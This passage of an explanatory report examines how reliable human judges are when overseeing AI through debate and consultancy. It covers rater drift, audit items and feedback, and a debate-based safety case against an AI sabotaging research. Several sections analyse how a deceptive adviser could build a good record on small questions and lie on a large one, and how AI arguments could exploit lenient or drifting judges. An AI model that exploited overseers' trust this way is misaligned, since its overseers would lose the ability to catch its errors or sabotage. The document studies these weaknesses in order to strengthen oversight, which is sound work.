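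Training a model to win debates has had a better result. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) had a small language model debate copies of itself about stories and rewarded it for persuading the judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo they had trained on human verdicts from earlier debate experiments. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points as the debaters improved, although their rewards did not depend on which answers were correct. Training consultants to persuade the judge produced no such improvement.

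An opponent makes a misleading argument less likely to win, so debate training is less likely to reward such arguments. But much of debate's advantage again came from letting the judge compare opposing cases. The judge was nearly as accurate as in debates when it read two consultants' cases for opposing answers, each written without seeing the other. Training the consultants further still did not improve the judge's accuracy. Arnesen and colleagues' result is encouraging for human judges, but nobody has shown that human judges would gain the same 4 points or keep gaining as debaters become more capable.

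### A good record from an adviser who is waiting

In the cases above, the AI's record is misleading because the model has changed. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) analysed a different problem, in which the adviser's motives are unknown. An adviser becomes credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information, and can sometimes benefit from a lie that uses up this credibility.

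As a simplified example, suppose a judge faces four questions worth 1 point each, then one worth 10. The adviser is equally likely to be honest or to be an opponent who gains whatever the judge loses. The judge learns the right answer after every question, follows the advice until the first lie, and ignores all later advice.

An opponent who lies on the first question gains 1 point and is never believed again. If the opponent instead tells the truth four times, giving up 4 points, and then gains 10 by lying on the large question, the net gain is 6. Waiting scores more than lying immediately as long as the large question is worth more than 5 points. Until the lie, the opponent is as useful to the judge as an honest adviser would be.

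The judge can use Bayes' rule to work out what the four true answers prove:

chance that the adviser is honest = h / [h + (1 − h) × tⁿ]

Here h is the initial chance that the AI is honest, n is the number of true answers it has given, and t is the chance that an opponent would tell the truth on each question. When h is 50% and n is 4, the result depends heavily on t.

| How an opponent behaves | Chance that the adviser is honest | Chance that the advice on the large question is true |
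|---|---|---|
| Lies half the time on every question | 94% | 97% |
| Lies on 10% of small questions and always on the large one | 60% | 60% |
| Lies only on the large question | 50% | 50% |

If opponents save their lies for the large question, four true answers before it are no evidence of honesty, and neither are four hundred, because every adviser would have given them. A true answer on a large question is much better evidence. If an opponent would tell the truth there only 20% of the time, a single true answer raises the chance that the adviser is honest from 50% to 83%. So a good record on routine cases is weaker evidence when the stakes rise.

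A judge who understands this will be more careful with the large question, which makes waiting less profitable. In theory, opponents should then wait only some of the time. *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2021) tested this with students in Paris. Each game had 20 questions, and the fifth counted five times as much as the others. One adviser in five was a computer that always told the truth, and the rest were students who earned more when the judge was further from the truth.

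The theory predicted that about 14% of the student advisers would tell the truth four times and then lie on the fifth question, but 28% did. They earned an average of 361 points over the first five questions, compared with 292 for those who lied sooner. Among judges who had received four true answers, 57% kept increasing their trust in the adviser through the fifth question, while only 24% became more cautious when they reached it.

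Judges learned from being deceived. In the last two of five games, 30% of those who had already met an adviser who waited to deceive them became more cautious at the fifth question, compared with 3% of those who had not. But they learned this by being deceived on the question that mattered most, and an organisation overseeing an AI could not safely learn this way.

An AI adviser could in theory earn a judge's trust when the stakes are small and exploit it when they are large, but no judge experiment has shown this. Jones and colleagues' participants did believe a previously helpful assistant when it was wrong, but the researchers had chosen its answers, so the assistant was not waiting for a chance to mislead them. To do that, an AI would need an aim that conflicts with the judge's and a way to tell large stakes from small ones, and it would have to give up immediate gains.

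### Whether a learning judge can keep up

A judge who learns the correct answers can detect a large, sudden change fairly quickly. Suppose a judge suspects that an AI's accuracy has fallen from 90% to 70%, and the AI gets 14 of the next 20 answers right. That result is about 22 times as likely at 70% accuracy as at 90%. But if the judge learns the correct answer in only one case out of twenty, collecting 20 results takes 400 verdicts, or more than 13 days at thirty a day. Similarly strong evidence of a fall from 95% to 93% would take about 800 cases with known answers.

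Judges have a harder time keeping up with a model that adapts to them, because whatever they learn changes which behaviour benefits the model. An experiment with image classifiers tested this under favourable conditions, extending an experiment from the original 2018 debate proposal. The judge was a small classifier that saw only four of an image's 36 squares. An agent that saw the whole image made a claim about what it showed, such as a handwritten 7, and chose squares to support that claim. In consultancy the agent chose all four squares, while in debate an opponent chose two of them.

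Some of the judges had trained on randomly chosen squares and then stopped learning. As consultants became better at choosing squares that would sway these judges, the share of the consultants' claims that were correct fell by 3 to 23 percentage points across six sets of images. In debates, the change in the share of correct claims ranged from a 4-point drop to a 2-point rise.

Other judges kept training on the squares the agents showed them and were told the correct answer each time. On handwritten digits, judges who also saw the agent's claim were right about 94% of the time in consultancy, and no more often in debate. A judge who saw four random squares and no claim was right 61% of the time. Continued training had largely removed the weakness that consultants exploited, and debate's advantage along with it.

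These judges ended up believing almost every claim. This worked because they could still catch some lies, so the agents usually did best by telling the truth.

The judges who kept learning also had an easier task, because their consultants searched only 1,296 combinations of squares for each image, while the strongest consultants facing the other judges searched all 58,905. A human judge who reviews thirty arguments a day and seldom learns the correct answer would adapt far more slowly than a classifier. The agents also treated each image as a separate game, so none could gain by telling the truth about one image in order to be believed about the next.

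## Using the same human judges for a long time in oversight

An organisation that keeps the same judges for years may hope that they will get better with experience. This hope depends on five assumptions, some much better supported than others.

1. Judges see many AI arguments. An employee who reads thirty a day sees about 7,500 in a working year, so this premise is safe.
2. They receive usable signals of which arguments were wrong. This is doubtful outside experiments, because organisations can check few answers afterwards.
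3. They change how they judge in response. People who learn the correct answers do this within a few cases, but Jones and colleagues and Liu and colleagues got different results for people who do not.
4. The change improves their discrimination and is not only discounting. The evidence for this is weak, because most of the change that researchers have measured looks like discounting.
5. The AI does not change faster than they learn. Developers often update their models and may train them on the judges' own verdicts, so nobody can take this for granted.

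An organisation has the most control over the second premise, because it decides how much feedback to provide.

### How rarely a judge learns of an error

Suppose 2% of the AI's answers are wrong, and someone later checks a random 5% of all answers. The chance that a given decision leads to the discovery of an error is

0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001

The employee therefore learns that an answer was false about once in 1,000 decisions, or once every 33 working days. They will already have rejected some of these false answers. If they accept half of all false arguments, like the invented judge in the signal detection example, they will learn of only three or four mistaken acceptances a year.

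The same checks confirm 49 right answers for every error they find, so the judge mostly learns that accepting is safe. The checks also find fewer errors as the AI improves. If only 0.5% of its answers are wrong, the judge will learn of an error less than twice a year.

Checking suspicious answers first would find more errors per check. But if the judge's own doubts determine which answers look suspicious, the checks will mostly find errors the judge had already noticed. Sharing errors among judges would help more. Twenty judges with the same workload would together have about three discovered errors a week, and all twenty could study each error. They would learn even more if they judged the case before seeing the answer, which would make the case an audit item.

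### How many audit items an organisation needs

Audit items can give judges many more signals. Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* describes a common version used in examinations, where organisers mix answers that experts have already scored into each rater's work. If 5% of the employee's cases are audit items and half of those contain false arguments, 1,000 decisions will include 25 false arguments with known answers, plus the one real error that later checks reveal.

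The organisation also needs enough items to tell a real decline from bad luck. Suppose a judge has been right on 85% of audit items and the organisation wants to notice a fall to 75%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. The number of items it needs is

n = [1.645 × √(0.85 × 0.15) + 0.842 × √(0.75 × 0.25)]² / (0.85 − 0.75)² ≈ 91

Here 1.645 and 0.842 are the z-values for 95% and 80%. With 91 items, the organisation would raise the alarm if the judge got 71 or fewer right. The table shows how long the employee would take to judge enough items at 1.5 a day (5% of the workload).

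| Fall in accuracy | Audit items needed | Working days |
|---|---|---|
| 85% to 70% | 43 | 29 |
| 85% to 75% | 91 | 61 |
| 85% to 80% | 342 | 228 |

A large decline could therefore go unnoticed for a month or more, and a small one for most of a year. These figures also assume that the organisation knows the original 85% exactly. If it has to estimate the 85% from a sample as large as the later one, it needs about 197 items in each period to detect a fall to 75%.

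It takes even more items to tell a careless judge from one who has only become stricter. With 91 items, the hypothetical judge's d′ of 1.28 would have a margin of error of about ±0.6. Pooling ten similar judges would reduce the margin to about ±0.2, but the result would describe only the group.

### Whether audit items improve judging

Practice cases with known answers can help people find rare errors if the cases resemble real ones. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the ordinary displays contained a T, and students got no feedback on them. They missed fewer of these Ts when the researchers added 50 displays with feedback, either in one block or scattered through the task. False alarms remained rare, which suggests that students had become better at finding the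 letter, not only more willing to report it.

In a later experiment, students looked for two letters, T and O, and the extra displays helped more with the letter that appeared in them more often. Eye tracking suggested that students were drawn to shapes resembling that letter but did not inspect more of the display. If an organisation planted only arithmetic mistakes, its judges might similarly become better at checking arithmetic but no better at noticing that an argument had left out an important study.

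The method has drawbacks. Becker and colleagues' extra displays made up a sixth of what the students saw in those sessions, so a 5% share of audit items may have less effect. The bursts of retraining that worked for Wolfe and colleagues also increased false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. The money might be better spent on a second judge, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case.

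Airports already combine measurement with practice. As Becker and colleagues describe, many countries require a system called Threat Image Projection, which adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of passengers' bags. The system tells screeners immediately when they have spotted one. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must take further training.

### Whether audit items are too easy

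An organisation can write audit items only for questions it can already answer, but oversight matters most on questions nobody can answer yet. A judge could therefore do well on audit items and still miss the most important errors. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that training pressure may leave AI systems making mostly the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch. It also says that AI errors are likely to differ from human ones, which would make realistic audit items harder for people to write.

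Debate can widen the gap, because debaters influence which questions reach the judge. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), distinguishes the questions people normally receive from those that trained debaters would bring them. Suppose a judge is wrong on 1% of ordinary questions. If debaters steer 30% of their debates to questions in that 1%, the judge will get at least 30% of the debates wrong.

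One way to make audit items harder is to choose questions that are hard for the judge but not for everyone. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, propose starting with questions whose answers the experimenters know but the judge does not. For example, a molecular biologist could write items that the employee with the general science degree cannot check, though this works only until the AI knows more than the biologist.

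The organisation could also investigate a random sample of real cases much more thoroughly, perhaps by giving each one to a team of specialists. This would produce the most realistic items, but if 2% of answers are wrong, the specialists would have to investigate about 2,250 cases to find 45 wrong answers. They might also miss some of the same errors as the judge.

A cheaper option is to have the AI argue for answers known to be false. The arguments would have its usual style and persuasive skill. However, a model told to defend a falsehood may argue differently from one that has made a mistake or is trying to mislead people for reasons of its own.

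Easy items are still useful for detecting change, because a judge whose accuracy on them falls from 85% to 75% has probably become worse at hard cases too. An organisation can therefore reasonably use audits to decide when a judge needs a rest or more training. But high accuracy on easy items is weak evidence of accuracy on hard ones, so the organisation should not conclude from an 85% audit score that the judge catches 85% of the AI's errors.

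### Feedback and scoring

Quick feedback lets judges connect a mistake with the reasoning that led to it, but it can also make them too lenient when errors are rare. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) showed people coloured dots and asked whether each was blue. Partway through, the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10%. People who learned the right answer after each dot became less willing to call an ambiguous dot blue, while those without feedback became more willing. Both groups' ability to distinguish the colours hardly changed.

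If people treat false arguments the way they treated blue dots, judges who receive feedback on all their ordinary work will let more doubtful arguments through as the AI improves, while judges without feedback may start to reject sound ones. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, similarly found that when unethical requests became rare, people began to see innocuous ones as unethical.

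The stricter judgments do not appear in every task. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, review studies in which people looked for road hazards or abnormal blood cells. Withholding feedback prevented the bias towards reporting nothing, but did not reliably create the opposite bias. This finding and the success of retraining bursts suggest that organisations should concentrate feedback on audit items, where false arguments are common.

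Judges also need a reason to give honest probabilities. The logarithmic rule that Michael and colleagues used provides one, but an organisation can apply it only to cases with known answers. If half of the audit items are false and judges know that only those items affect their pay, they do best by treating every case as if it had an even chance of being false. The invented judge would then reject about 26% of true arguments, even though 98% of the arguments in the real workload are true. If that is too many, the organisation should make fewer audit items false or penalise judges more heavily for rejecting true ones.

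Training in probability may have lasting benefits. Irving and Askell cite research in which brief training still improved people's forecasts of world events one to two years later. Unlike forecasters, however, judges often don't find out whether they were right.

### Keeping judges or replacing them

New judges have not seen the AI repeat the same claims dozens of times or grown used to approving its answers. Replacing judges would also make it harder for an AI to earn one person's trust and then exploit it, as the adviser in Sobel's model does. But an organisation that replaces its judges loses whatever they have learned. Examination boards also have to choose between keeping and replacing their examiners, and some of their records cover more than a decade.

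Researchers who study examinations use the term "rater drift" for a change over time in a scorer's severity, accuracy or use of the scale. Palermo (2022), in *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts*, looked for drift among 1,329 people who scored short written answers by American school students. Audit items made up 5% of the answers, and the raters scored an average of about 485 each.

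The raters' accuracy as a group did not change over time, but individuals varied considerably from day to day. More experienced raters were no more accurate than others. Scores on the qualifying test predicted accuracy better than experience did, although each set in the test contained only ten answers. Palermo's data mostly cover a few weeks on each question, and supervisors were correcting raters who did badly, so the result does not show that unsupervised judges would stay accurate for years.

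Longer studies have found some drift. Neittaanmäki and Lamprianou (2024), in *All types of experience are equal, but some are more equal*, followed 104 raters of a Finnish speaking test from 2009 to 2019. Raters became slightly more lenient as they gained experience, and those who skipped scoring sessions were more likely to become inconsistent.

Drift can also make judges harsher. In a clinical examination described in *DRIFT happens, sometimes*, this gave an advantage to candidates whom examiners saw early. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that essay raters became harsher on some traits and more lenient on others, but the overall effect was less than one point on scales that spanned 432 to 582 points. Measurement Incorporated is a scoring company that employs Palermo.

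Turnover also affects the group. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) studied the raters of a national English exam from 2002 to 2014. A rater's severity in one year was a poor predictor of their severity in the next. The group became more stable when its members stayed and less stable when many newcomers arrived at once.

These results favour replacing a few judges at a time and retesting people when they return from a long break. They also support keeping experienced judges for consistency, but give little reason to think experience makes judges more accurate.

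Judging AI arguments also differs from scoring examinations in ways that could make drift worse. Examination raters can read the whole answer and compare it with a rubric, while the employee cannot check the biology. Unlike students, an AI system might also train on thousands of verdicts from the people who will judge its work.

### Hiding which model is speaking

If judges do not know which model wrote an argument, the model's reputation cannot lead them to accept it. Source labels can affect trust. Chu and Huang cite an experiment in which people trusted identical content more when it was labelled as human-written. Hiding the source also makes it harder for a model to benefit from trust that judges developed on easy cases.

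But a judge who cannot see a model's record will sometimes set the wrong threshold, though this may reduce accuracy less than it seems. Suppose half the arguments come from a model that is right 95% of the time, and half from one that is right 70% of the time. A judge with a d′ of 1.28 who knows the source and sets the best threshold for each model will be right about 86.5% of the time. If the same judge has to use one threshold for both, accuracy falls to about 85%.

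The judge may still recognise a model by its style, so hiding its name gives only partial protection. Nobody seems to have tested whether judges who work with hidden sources for months stay more accurate. An organisation that hides the source should still record which model wrote each argument. Otherwise, it cannot tell whether a fall in accuracy comes from the judge or from a new model.

### Fresh calibration after an update

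After a model update, an organisation could ask each judge to work through a new set of audit items containing the new model's arguments. A set of 91 items would take a judge about three days, or about a seventh of their working time if the developer released a new version every month.

A smaller test would often be enough after a minor update, and some updates may need no test. A test is worth running only if its result could change a later decision enough to justify the cost. Chu and Huang found that most language models apply this rule badly. In part of their benchmark, a model chooses whether to test a partner's work before one of two partners is replaced. The seven models bought 108 unnecessary tests, 61 of which could not have reduced later costs even if they had been free. Organisations could make the same mistake by testing judges on things that will not affect how they use those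 judges.

Calibration is most worthwhile when judges have learned where the old model tends to fail, because those lessons can mislead them about the new one. Showing them the new model's known failures may help, but an organisation will know of few in the first weeks.

### Requiring a rebuttal before a decision

A mandatory rebuttal prevents judges from deciding before an opponent has answered. In Michael and colleagues' debates, a quarter of the wrong verdicts came after a single round, so the rule addresses a source of error. However, it also requires judges to read more, even in cases they would have decided correctly without the rebuttal.

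A rebuttal also helps little if the judge has misunderstood the question. In an informal debate about computer science organised by Irving and Askell, the lay judge chose the dishonest expert because of such a misunderstanding. The honest expert could not correct it without knowing what the judge was thinking. In their next debate, Irving and Askell let a judge ask questions throughout.

Some early evidence for simple oversight procedures may also be too optimistic. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed earlier work and concluded that its good results were probably due in part to human judges knowing things the models did not. That advantage shrinks as models improve. An organisation should therefore test a rebuttal rule on questions where its judges don't know more than the models.

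### AI judges trained on human verdicts

Developers train models to predict human verdicts partly because people are too slow to judge every answer during training. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael (2024) said that an AI judge in earlier research had believed a lone adviser about 90% of the time. His team later replaced it with a judge trained to be better calibrated. He expects debate to need many people and a lot of feedback to work.

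A model trained on human judges' verdicts learns to accept what the judges accepted, including their mistakes. Suppose a group of judges accepts 50% of false arguments in the first half of a year and 69% in the second, because the AI's writing has become more fluent. A model that reproduces the whole year's verdicts will accept about 60% of false arguments, and one that reproduces only the second half's verdicts will accept 69%. Both could match the verdicts they were trained on perfectly, so comparing them with those verdicts would not reveal the problem.

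The human judges might recover after a rest or some retraining, but the model will keep the lenient standard until someone retrains it. If developers use it in the meantime to train the AI that writes the arguments, that AI will learn to make the kinds of false argument the judges had begun to accept, and the judges will then see more of them.

Not all drift causes this problem. If one judge becomes harsher while another becomes more lenient, a model trained on both may learn something close to their original average. The day-to-day variation that Palermo found could cancel out this way, but a gradual shift towards leniency across a whole group, like the one in Finland, would not. Judging AI arguments could produce such shared shifts, because all the judges read arguments from the same system.

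Organisations can limit the damage by recording who gave each verdict and when, then leaving out verdicts from periods with poor audit results. UK AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* suggests testing whether giving less weight to poorly calibrated judges helps. The AI judge also needs its own audit, with correct answers that do not come from the judges it imitates. Because it does not get tired, it can be tested on thousands of items, as long as those items stay out of its training data.

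### What oversight plans assume about judges

Irving and Askell argued in 2019 that AI safety needed social scientists because methods like debate depend on how well people judge. They suggested that debate might correct the biases of judges above some threshold of ability but worsen those of weaker judges. They called this only an intuition, and nobody has found the threshold. If it exists, a small decline in the ability of judges just above it could matter far more than it appears to in the audit figures.

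In "AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" (2019), Irving and Askell hoped to find or train "superjudges", by analogy with the amateur forecasters who predicted world events unusually well and stayed accurate for years. They also listed seven questions for social scientists, such as whether people can learn to judge better and whether the skill carries over to new subjects. None of the questions is about whether judges stay good after thousands of cases.

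A more detailed plan from UK AISI, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), also depends on human judgment. A safety case sets out a developer's reasons and evidence for thinking that people can use a system safely in a given setting. The paper outlines one for an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The developer would train the AI through debate before deployment and continue this training during use, which should keep its share of wrong answers below a limit. Some errors would be acceptable, on the assumption that successful sabotage would require many of them.

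In this plan, a simulated human judge decides who wins. The safety case therefore depends on people making little systematic error in judging what is true, and on the simulation adding little of its own when it imitates them. Buhl and colleagues worry only about systematic errors because they expect random ones to average out during training. They consider getting good human input one of the hardest parts of the plan and propose trial debates to test it. They note that results from subjects with checkable answers, such as mathematics, may not apply to other subjects.

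A trial debate shows how accurate the human judges were at the time. If they later become more lenient and the developer updates the simulation with their new verdicts, the simulation may still match them while both become less accurate. Continued training would not correct this, because it rewards the AI for whatever the simulated judge accepts, so the AI could make more errors without earning a lower reward.

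Even a modest change in judging could matter. Suppose the AI takes 1,000 actions in a run, its errors are independent, and sabotage requires 20 bad actions. With an error rate of 1%, the chance of 20 or more errors is about 0.3%. If lenient judging allows the error rate to rise to 2%, the chance is about 53%. These numbers are invented, but Buhl and colleagues' argument relies on this kind of calculation, and they cautiously treat every error as maximally harmful.

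*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes a way to tolerate some human mistakes without knowing where they are. One debater tries to prove a claim, and the other can overrule the human's answers on a small share of questions. The first debater can then win only with an argument that would still hold if that many of the human's answers were wrong. The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and the method requires a limit on how often people are wrong.

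A commenter on the post asked how anyone could verify that limit on questions without known answers. One reply was that slower and more expensive human judgments could provide some evidence. Another suggestion, offered as less than ideal, was to raise the limit until the AI stopped making useful progress and then lower it a little. Neither method would settle the limit permanently, because one that was realistic for a group of judges in January might be too low for the same group in December.

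Safety-critical industries use safety cases to manage risks throughout a system's life, but *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that research on safety cases for AI alignment rarely gives this enough attention. For a plan that relies on human judges, the developer would need to repeat the trial debates at regular intervals, using the current judges and the current AI's arguments. If the judges' accuracy fell below the level the safety case assumed, the developer could no longer use that safety case to justify keeping the system in use.
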